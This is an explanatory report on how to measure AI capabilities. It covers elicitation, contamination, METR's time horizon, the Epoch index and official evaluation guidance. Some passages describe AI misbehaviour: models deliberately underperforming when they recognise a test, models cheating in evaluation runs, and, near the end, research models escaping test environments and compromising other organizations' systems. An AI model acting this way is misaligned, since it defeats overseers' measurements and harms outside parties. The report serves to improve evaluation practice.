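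A measure has hypothesis validity if its scores confirm something already known. If GPQA-Diamond measured levels of science for AI models as it does for people, items labeled "expert" should be harder for models than items labeled "undergraduate". NIST found a weak relationship between these labels and difficulty for models, which is a reason to be careful with the phrase "graduate-level". The other two kinds of evidence concern whether the measure looks reasonable (face validity) and what effects its use has (consequential validity).

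These checks can conflict. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that structural and predictive tests of validity disagreed about economic benchmarks for leading AI models. Wallach and colleagues set no threshold for "valid enough", but they ask for stronger evidence when the stakes are higher and a new check whenever someone uses a test in a new setting.

### How hard the evaluator tries

The definition of an ability should also state how much help the model gets. Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows the level of ability the evaluator wants to measure. Let p(m) be an agent's success rate with set-up m. At least three quantities could then be the target:

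- Typical performance is the average of p(m) over the set-ups people really use.
- Best achievable performance is the highest p(m) that anyone could reach within a stated budget.
- A lower bound is the p(m) of the best set-up the evaluator has found so far.

The software company that wants its bugs repaired needs to know how well the model performs in its own set-up, while a government worried about misuse needs to know the best achievable performance, since an attacker can try many set-ups and keep the one that works. Any single test estimates p(m) for one set-up, and the best achievable rate is at least as high as that p(m). For example, Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on SWE-bench Pro with Claude Code than with a standardized scaffold, so its score with the standardized scaffold was not an upper limit on its performance.

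If an agent fails a hacking task in all 20 attempts, the upper limit on its chance of success is about 14%, with 95% confidence. That limit applies only to further attempts with the same set-up, not to an agent with a better debugger, ten times the token budget or extra training on similar tasks. Further failures with the same set-up would lower the limit but would add no evidence about these other set-ups.

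An upper bound on the best achievable performance requires an assumption about the set-ups nobody tried. An evaluator might argue that more work would add little, because skilled people worked on the agent for a month and their early changes helped a lot but the later ones hardly helped. This argument can be persuasive, but it relies on a judgment about diminishing returns that no formula can convert into a 95% interval. The evaluator can at least report the hours, the budget and the methods tried, so that readers can judge how much further an attacker might improve the agent's performance.

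Searching for the best set-up also biases the score upward. If ten set-ups each had a true accuracy of 70% on the 200 chemistry questions, and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best would score about 73.5% on average, purely by luck. METR guards against this by choosing the scaffold on a small development set and then running it on a separate, larger test set. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff then check whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated in any runs.

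### Contamination and awareness of being tested

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives two conditions for treating a strong benchmark result as a sign of wider ability. The model must not have trained on the benchmark's data, and it must have learned the concepts the benchmark is about. Outsiders often can't check the first condition because they don't know what was in the training data.

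Even modest contamination can shift a score by more than its reported margin of error. Suppose 50 of the 200 chemistry questions leaked into a model's training data, and the model answers all 50 correctly. It gets 90 of the other 150 right, or 60%. Its total score is 140 out of 200, or 70%, with an interval from 64% to 76%. For new questions of the same kind, the better estimate is 60%, which lies outside that interval.

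An evaluator can check for contamination by testing the model on a new batch of questions. A lower score could also mean that the new questions are harder, so the evaluator should give both batches to some models that cannot have seen either. If only the suspect model scores lower on the new batch, contamination is the more likely explanation. A model can fail the second condition without any leak, for instance by learning that the longest option is usually correct. Rewriting the options to similar lengths would then lower its score.

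A model may also behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested, an effect that belongs to the context term in Jo and Wilson's equation. This can raise the score if the model works more carefully than in ordinary use, or lower it if the model hides an ability that it expects to cause trouble. The bias equals the share of test runs in which the model recognizes the test, multiplied by how much recognition changes its success rate. If a model recognizes the test in 40% of runs and succeeds in 80% of those but 60% of the rest, it scores 68%. Users would see a 60% success rate if nothing in their requests looked like a test.

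Repeated trials cannot reveal whether a model performs better or worse because it recognizes a test, since every trial is part of the test. Evaluators can make tasks look more like real work and see whether the results change. If they don't, the model may have recognized both versions as tests. For a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, deliberate underperformance is the greater worry, and another reason to treat a low score as a lower bound on ability.

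### A 61-point drop in medicine

A score with none of these problems can still poorly predict what happens when people use the model. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes a randomized trial of language models as medical assistants. The models identified the condition 95% of the time when given a complete case description written by doctors. Members of the public who discussed the cases with the models identified the condition 34% of the time, no better than people without a model.

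Raman and colleagues split the 61-point gap by dropping one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Accuracy afterward | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors write a complete description in one prompt | 95% | |
| Patients write the prompt | 83% | 12 points |
| Patients and model have a conversation | 64% | 19 points |
| The patient, not the model, gives the final answer | 34% | 30 points |

The first two drops come from task assumptions, which concern whether the test's conversations resemble real ones. An evaluator can check these by comparing the benchmark with real conversations, and can reduce the gap by building a better benchmark. The last drop comes from an outcome assumption, that a correct answer from the model leads to a correct decision by the patient. To test that, an evaluator also has to observe what patients do after the conversation.

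Another trial they discuss shows the failure of a different outcome assumption, that favorable opinions are a proxy for better care. Health workers viewed notes written with a model's help more favorably, but the model did not make them any better at giving tests to the patients who needed them.

The split is rough. Changing the order of the first two steps could change their sizes, though not their total. The 30 points are the remainder, so they include any other difference between the trial and the earlier steps. Raman and colleagues say the numbers may not carry over to other settings. The numbers also vary within this trial. For deciding what to do next, such as staying home or going to the hospital, accuracy fell only from 56% to 44%.

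Both figures are valid measurements, the 95% of diagnosis from complete information and the 34% of patients working with a model. It would be a mistake to treat the 34% as an upper bound on the model's medical knowledge or the 95% as a forecast of how much patients will benefit. The government in the chemistry example must likewise choose between measuring what a model can answer and measuring what a novice could do with its help.

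*Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the makers of a benchmark publish its assumptions on a "BenchmarkCard", covering points such as who wrote the questions and who makes the final decision. A hospital could then mark which assumptions hold for it. The paper also recommends testing the task assumptions first, then running behavioral studies or trials to test the outcome assumptions. This order makes sense because conversations are much cheaper to collect than trial results.

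### METR's time horizon

Some groups combine many results into a scale of ability instead of reporting a percentage on one benchmark. METR's scale is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which an agent succeeds half the time. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the agent itself can run, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

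Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the estimand a formal definition. Let p(t) be an agent's average success rate over all tasks in some population that take people time t. If p(t) always falls as t rises, the 50% horizon is the t at which p(t) equals 0.5. METR estimates it with a logistic curve,

log(p / (1 − p)) = β(log h − log t),

where h is the horizon and β controls how quickly success falls with length. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). With a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, that is only about 70 minutes.

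The definition depends on a population of tasks. METR's suite had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all scored automatically. When METR enlarged an earlier suite in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. METR (2026) judged that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different quantities.

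The curve also treats the human times as known. METR usually takes the geometric mean of successful people's times, but for 29% of the tasks it uses an expert's estimate. In its note on modelling assumptions, METR estimates that 80% of individual times are within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Because the times are noisy, the longest ones are probably overestimates. Correcting for this might reduce the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. The published intervals don't include this uncertainty.

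It is also unclear whether human time measures difficulty for AI at all. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve fitted to 26 models. The curve is close to straight in most places but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicts held-out results better than the straight line does, but they don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

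### Why the intervals widen

METR computes its intervals by resampling task families, then tasks, then attempts, which treats the tasks as a sample from a wider population. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the estimate was about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally and attributes the wide interval to a nearly saturated test.

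To locate the task length at which success falls to 50%, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, but its suite has few very long tasks and none over 30 hours. If a model fails five of the ten longest tasks, about 5% of redraws will have two or fewer failures among the ten. The fitted curve will then cross 50% far beyond the longest task, which is how the upper end of an interval can reach 66 hours. The lower end is closer to the estimate because the suite has plenty of shorter tasks to rule out a short horizon. A shallow curve widens the interval further. With a β of 0.6, misjudging the success rate at one length as 62% instead of 50% changes the horizon by a factor of 2.3.

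Beyond the range of the data, the estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the curve. METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had kept the curve shallow, and without them it could drop more steeply.

By May 2026, METR was warning on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update in November, added much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every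 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, which would be inside the old interval for Opus 4.6, so the two point estimates alone don't show how much models improved between February and November.

### Critics of the time horizon and METR's replies

The blog post *How to game the METR plot* objects that people draw conclusions about companies and countries from just 14 tasks. It also points out that the curve fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results poorly. The model solved nearly 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, which pulled the curve down.

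METR agrees that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction, but says its intervals already account for this. Fitting alternative curves lowers its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, which generally leaves them within those intervals. This answers the complaint for readers who check the intervals, but headlines usually give only the point estimate.

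The 80% horizon is less reliable. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty, that the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it, and that METR's 80% figures are off by an order of magnitude. METR's own alternative curves raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%.

METR also looked for signs of contamination, since about 15% of its tasks are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10% when those tasks were removed, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to just over 7 hours. Nearly all of the fall came from a handful of AI research tasks. The scores alone don't show whether the model had trained on those tasks or is simply good at tasks of that kind. METR suspects the second, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

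METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defends the trend in time horizons more strongly than the individual values. It found that horizons doubled about every seven months, so even a tenfold error in every horizon would shift a forecast by only about two years. This argument holds if the error is the same for all models. But noise in the longest tasks mostly affects the newest models, which have the most influence on the apparent direction of the trend.

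The horizon still doesn't measure work in general, and "a week of human work" means a week of work with a checkable result. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and its agents did worse on messier tasks. The people it timed also knew little about each project, like new hires. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

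### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks, including ones that different models took at different times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying method, which places model abilities and benchmark difficulties on one scale. The method resembles item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of items.

Suppose model A scores 60% on test 1 and model B scores 85% on test 2. They have no test in common, but model C took both, scoring 50% on test 1 and 80% on test 2. If success depends on ability minus difficulty, A's lead over C on test 1 implies that A would score about 86% on test 2, so A and B are about equally able. Ho and colleagues use chains of such comparisons to compare models across years, even after the early benchmarks have become too easy. Their method doesn't assume how fast ability grows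 with time or computing power, which makes the scale suitable for detecting an acceleration.

The comparison works only if C is equally typical on both tests. If C had seen some of test 2 during training and would otherwise have scored 70%, A's predicted score would fall to 78% and B would be clearly better. One contaminated model can distort the comparison of two clean ones, although a large collection of results dilutes the effect. Like any single ability score, the index also hides how a model's ability varies by subject, so the ranking of two models with different strengths depends on which benchmarks Epoch includes.

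Uncertainty also grows when models score near the top of the tests. On the log-odds scale, the step from 98% to 99% is as large as the step from 50% to 67%. On a 200-item benchmark, the second step is 34 questions but the first is only two, few enough for a couple of errors in the answer key to hide. A very capable model's position on the index therefore depends on the few benchmarks that are still hard for it, and an interval should show how far the index would move if different hard benchmarks were chosen.

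An index value has no unit. Its zero point and spacing are conventions, so a five-point gap is meaningful only relative to other gaps on the same scale. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a trade-off of combining many benchmarks. METR's horizon is easier to understand because it is tied to the time humans take to complete tasks, but it can use only tasks that have a human completion time. The index is better suited to a claim that one model is more capable than another across many subjects. A claim about how much software work an agent could take over requires a measure like the horizon and evidence that the work resembles METR's tasks.

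## What standards and guidance ask for, and what evaluators report

Official guidance on testing AI models is recent and mostly voluntary. It is fairly firm that evaluators should decide what they are measuring before they run a test, but much vaguer about how they should report uncertainty afterward. METR and Epoch AI publish uncertainty intervals and explain their methods largely by choice.

### Legal force

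In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft of AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations. NIST describes the draft's practices as preliminary and wants developers, outside evaluators and organizations that use AI to adopt them voluntarily. The comment period ended on March 31. In July, the guide from NAAIMES, the international network of government institutes, still linked to the initial draft.

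That guide is also only advice, written for third-party evaluators who run existing benchmarks. According to UK AISI, some members of the network published shorter posts on related questions. The post on reporting, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, comes from Canada's AI Safety Institute, which is part of the industry department ISED.

The European Union's guidance has more legal weight. The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models for large-scale risks, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out one way to comply. The experts who led the drafting describe the code as voluntary in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website. Companies that sign commit to its measures, and any others must meet their legal duty some other way. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, thinks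 the code may also indicate which norms will shape practice elsewhere.

International standards are at an earlier stage. NIST's *Outline* (2025) sketches a general standard for AI testing. NIST planned to submit a full draft to the committee that represents the United States in the relevant work of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. Such standards are also voluntary.

| Document | What evaluators should define | What they should report about uncertainty |
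|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | What they want to measure and how people will use the result | Confidence intervals or standard errors |
| NAAIMES guide | The reason for the test, the ability in precise terms, and anything the definition leaves out | A standard error, confidence interval or similar measure |
| Canadian post | The purpose of the test and the kind of use it should inform | Confidence intervals for almost all evaluations |
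| EU code | The attackers and the ordinary uses that the test has to match | Sample size, statistical significance and power, as examples of good evidence |
| NIST outline for ISO and IEC | Objectives and the requirements that follow from them | A warning that many findings are only probabilistic |

### NIST's draft and Princeton's objections

NIST wants evaluators to first write down their objective, and to record whether each benchmark measures the ability directly or is only a proxy for it, according to Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, a summary for the trade site ExecutiveGov.

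Practice 3.1, the advice on statistics, draws on NIST Technical Note 1900, the agency's framework for expressing measurement uncertainty. As Princeton University's comment on the draft explains, NIST names two sources of variation that add together, within-item and between-item variance. An evaluator who includes both is estimating what a later NIST report calls generalized accuracy. NIST also warns in Practice 3.1 that prompt formats and task conditions can change a score in ways the analysis doesn't account for.

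Practice 3.2 suggests that evaluators consider publishing the result for each item as well as the total. Item results may help readers more than an interval does. With them, for example, *evalci* could have used paired tests on the MMLU scores it compared. Practice 3.3 says evaluators should qualify their claims, which Smith takes to mean not generalizing a result beyond what the benchmark covers.

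The Princeton researchers object that the draft concentrates on average ability and says too little about reliability. NIST treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and precision. The researchers want reworded prompts and simulated faults, as well as repeated runs, to be a standard part of the design. They also want evaluators to state whether a person will check the agent's work, because an agent with 90% accuracy may be a good assistant but not good enough to work alone.

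The researchers also ask NIST to warn evaluators that errors in answer keys can distort measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy. An agent that solves a task and is confident about it will look overconfident if the key is wrong. When the researchers dropped tasks with known grading errors from a customer-service benchmark, nearly all agents got better scores for predicting their own success.

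The researchers make a sound case for repeated runs when reliability is the target, since a single run can't show whether an agent always fails on the same tasks. Their case is less convincing as a rule for every evaluation, because an evaluator interested in performance on similar questions often gains more from new items than from repeats. A default of two trials per item would require fewer runs than the researchers' five and would be enough to roughly separate NIST's two sources of variation.

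### Holding back items for the final score

In its guide, NAAIMES asks evaluators to define the ability they are evaluating "precisely and in advance", to measure any components separately, and to consider whether they are trying to predict a real outcome or measure an abstract ability. The guide's glossary calls preregistration best practice.

The guide's most specific advice is about tuning. Evaluators who try several prompts or settings should do so on different items from those used for the final score. NAAIMES considers tuning on the scored items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests two to five items for first experiments, 70% to 80% of the items for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the reported result.

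Splitting a small benchmark this way leaves few items for the reported result. The table shows different splits of the 200-item chemistry test, assuming one trial per item and a true accuracy of 70%.

| Items for tuning | Items for the final score | 95% margin for similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | The same 200 | 6.4 points, plus an upward bias |
| 40 | 160 | 7.1 |
| 140 | 60 | 11.6 |
| 160 | 40 | 14.2 |

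If the developer tries ten equally good set-ups on all 200 items and reports the best score, luck adds about 3.5 points under the assumptions used earlier. Using all 200 items narrows the margin of error, but the bias always makes the model look better and grows with the number of set-ups, so developers gain by trying more of them. Tuning on 40 items and reporting on the other 160 removes the bias and widens the margin only slightly. METR divides its tasks in a similar way. NAAIMES allows for this split in a footnote, which calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the tuning set is what typically matters.

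The guide also recommends a power analysis, where possible, to choose the number of items. Evaluators should base it on the items they hold back, because those items produce the result. For two models like the chemistry pair, a paired test on 200 items has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 9 points. With 60 items, the gap would have to be about 16 points for the same chance of detection.

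Interpreting results is outside the guide's scope. Its one line on intervals does not specify which items they should refer to, so an evaluator could follow every step and report an interval without knowing which claims it supports.

### Canada's worked example

The Canadian post is clearer about what an interval is for. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. ISED argues that people usually care less about those 100 questions than about how the model would do on relevantly similar ones, so the interval refers to the wider population of questions. The endpoints match the Wilson method, while the usual formula would give 76% to 90%.

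The post defines the interval slightly incorrectly, though, as the range of scores to expect if somebody repeated the test with different questions. A confidence interval is a range for the model's underlying accuracy. A second test's score would also vary with its own sample of questions, so the range for that score would be about 1.4 times as wide, from roughly 73% to 93%.

The post also compares this model with one that gets 87 right, and suggests that because their intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think the second is better. Overlap is an unreliable guide when both models answered the same questions, but the conclusion holds here. The strongest case for the second model is that it got the same 83 questions right and four more. Even then, if each of those four questions had been equally likely to favor either model, all four would favor the same model one time in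 eight.

### What the EU code requires

Companies that sign the EU code promise to evaluate their models with "high scientific and technical rigour", which covers internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting". External validity means that results can serve as a proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means that other people could get consistent results using the same data, code and conditions.

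The glossary lists ways to demonstrate each part. For internal validity, these include "large enough sample sizes", "measuring statistical significance and statistical power", keeping test questions out of the training data, and rerunning the evaluation under different conditions, such as with different prompts. Rerunning it would capture some of the variation that a standard error for a single set-up leaves out. These are only examples of what a company may show, and the definition doesn't mention confidence intervals or specify a minimum sample size.

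The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* is more definite about elicitation. Companies must at least match what a relevant attacker could get out of the model, and also match the way people are likely to use it. The first target is close to the best achievable performance and the second is close to typical performance, so one score will rarely serve for both. The code also requires that evaluators have enough time, and gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most risks. Evaluators need enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is.

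Under another part of the code, random error can affect whether a company has to bring in independent external evaluators. The company doesn't need them for a particular risk if its new model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model for that risk. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, "within a negligible margin of error". Other conditions concern new risk scenarios and known differences between the models.

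Some allowance for error is necessary. If the two models are equally capable and the company runs five benchmarks with independent errors, the new model has only about a 3% chance of scoring no higher than the other on all five. Without an allowance, nearly every equally safe model would therefore fail.

However, a model should not pass just because its score is not significantly higher. If the new model is truly 5 points better on a test like the 200-item chemistry benchmark, a paired comparison would find a significant gap only about 35% of the time. The more capable model would pass the other 65% of the time, and a company could raise that share by using a smaller test.

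A better method is to choose the largest increase that would be harmless and require the whole confidence interval for the gap to lie below it. If the two models got the same score on 200 items, the interval would run from −6.2 to 6.2 points, which rules out an increase of 7 points but not one of 3. To rule out a 3-point increase, the company would need about 850 items, even with equal scores. The code's requirement of "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement error fits this method. But it doesn't specify the margin's size, so each company has to decide what increase counts as negligible and defend its choice.

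### Drafts on whole systems and international standards

Two recent NIST drafts go beyond benchmark scores. One of them, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organization's own objectives. TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The organization chooses tests that produce data on the concepts it cares about, so the system's user sets the measurement target, rather than a benchmark's developer. The abstract does not cover uncertainty.

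NIST opened another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment on November 24, with a deadline of February 22. SI is short for "super intelligence", the agency's current term for AI. As NAAIMES explains, an uplift study measures whether AI improves a person's ability to do a task compared with a status quo such as searching the internet. The target is a difference between people with and without the model, so the evaluator has to define the comparison as carefully as the system. The medical trial discussed earlier measured such a difference.

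NIST's outline for an international standard distinguishes verification from validation, and the distinction also helps with choosing a measurement target. Verification checks whether a system meets its written specification, while validation checks whether it suits a particular use and so requires knowledge of the user and the setting. Suppose the software company's contract requires the agent to repair 60% of a listed set of bugs. Running the agent on that list would check this, which is verification. Deciding whether to let the agent work unsupervised next year is validation, and the same score is weaker evidence for that decision.

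The outline proposes to define validity and reliability, and perhaps measurement error. It raises the problem of drawing samples that support wider conclusions, and notes that evaluation results apply to a particular time. It does not prescribe statistical methods, because NIST thinks AI testing is changing too quickly to standardize them. That is a reasonable argument for leaving out specialized regressions, but a weaker one for leaving out basic reporting. The formula for the standard error of a mean is not changing, and a standard could require evaluators to state the target and the number of items without prescribing a method.

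### What evaluators publish

The best available figure for statistical reporting is still the 16% from the review of benchmark articles by Bean, Kearns and colleagues. The articles all predate this guidance, so the figure is a baseline and does not measure whether the guidance has worked. It also describes researchers who introduce benchmarks, and companies announcing a model may report differently.

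*Evaluation Cards*, from June 2026, covers more recent practice on a larger scale, with about 102,000 results from 30 organizations across 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The researchers checked whether each record included the settings and documentation a reader would need. They did not check for error bars.

| What they checked | Finding |
|---|---|
| Combinations of model, benchmark and metric that lack at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result | 96.5% |
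| Typical (median) share of documentation fields filled in for a benchmark | 10.7% |
| Model and benchmark pairs with results from only one party | 98.2% |
| Groups of results from several organizations that differ by more than a 5% threshold | 51.9% |

The basic settings include temperature, the prompt template and the limit on answer length. Where both a developer and a third party had reported a result, the developers' records included these settings 0.0% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the third parties' records.

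Some of these gaps may come from how the researchers gathered the data. They took the results from a shared repository and used software to fill in much of the benchmark documentation. The figures therefore show what is in a structured database, and developers may have disclosed more elsewhere, such as a temperature setting stated in a long PDF. Information missing from the database is still a problem for anyone comparing hundreds of scores, who can't read a long PDF for each one.

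The disagreement between organizations is larger than chance would produce and harder to attribute to missing documentation. If the threshold means 5 percentage points, two runs of the same model on the 200 chemistry questions would differ by more than that about one time in ten, and less often on a larger test. The researchers found such differences in about half of the groups. Differences in prompts, settings and scoring probably account for most of them, as Epoch AI suspected for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But only 1.8% of model and benchmark pairs had results from more than one party, and these may not be typical, because people may be more likely to retest a model when they doubt its score.

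Published scores can also leave it unclear what was measured. For example, the researchers trace a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH to its accuracy on one part of MATH-500, a smaller set of problems, as reported by Artificial Analysis. Their format records all of these details with each score. This identifies the test exactly, but a reader would still need to know whether the claim is about those problems or about similar ones.

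### Cost, headlines and secrecy

Money and time limit good evaluation, because more items, trials, judges and scaffolds all take one or the other. NAAIMES leaves open which practices a group with few resources should put first. To set priorities, France's evaluation institute, INESIA, has proposed that evaluators ask what decision the work will inform and which results would change it, then begin with light testing, according to UK AISI's summary.

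The software company could follow this advice by running a pilot. The company will let its agent work alone only if the success rate is above 60%. If the agent fixed 20 bugs in a random sample of 50, the 95% interval would run from 28% to 54%. That is below the 60% threshold, so the company could stop there and save the cost of testing the other 150.

An evaluator who has scored 200 items can calculate a simple standard error in a spreadsheet without running the model again, so the cost of extra runs does not explain why so many reports give no interval. The evaluator can also state in a few words whether the score describes "these 200 questions" or "questions like these".

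Paperwork may deter evaluators more than the calculations do. *Evaluation Cards* extracts 730 recommendations from 52 papers on evaluation practice, and although many must overlap, no small group could follow them all. The paper argues that forms and checklists duplicate work, and notes that people have not widely adopted this kind of documentation in the past. Its own system fills in most fields from existing records. This works for a model's name or a benchmark's size, but software can't recover an objective the evaluator never wrote down.

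Developers also have a motive to leave out intervals. The LeetCode study showed that suitable intervals can turn much of a ranking into ties, so a company that has just taken first place gains little from publishing one. This seems a more likely reason for missing intervals than that readers want one number and can't cope with a margin, though none of these studies tests it directly. Miller does describe a "highest number is best" mentality in the way people run and report tests, but opinion polls report a margin with their headline number, and "70%, give or take 6 points" is not hard to understand.

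Confidentiality is the strongest reason for withholding some details of an evaluation. The Canadian institute favors openness by default but says evaluators may need to keep three things private. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks and successful methods of getting around a model's safeguards could both help an attacker, and test questions can end up in later models' training data if they are published. When a dataset is kept private, ISED's post suggests describing how the evaluators built and checked it, perhaps with invented examples, and sharing more with governments and developers than with the public.

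Evaluators who keep their questions private can still report the number of items, the number of trials, the target and the margin of error, since these reveal almost nothing about the questions. They could also publish results for each item under code numbers. If two models' results used the same codes, anyone could run a paired test without seeing the questions, and a code for each group of related questions would let them compute clustered standard errors.

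Outsiders would still have to trust the evaluator. In the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz points out that the most important findings about the leading models are also the hardest to verify, because evaluations of unreleased models remain largely inaccessible outside the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that research models got out of their test environments and compromised other organizations' systems. Holz credits them for reporting this but notes that nobody outside the companies could have discovered or checked it.

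Under the EU code, a company can support its claim of reproducibility by securely giving the AI Office enough of its evaluation data, code and elicitation methods. Regulators could then recalculate an interval or rerun a test without making dangerous questions public. Everyone else would still have to rely on what the company publishes.
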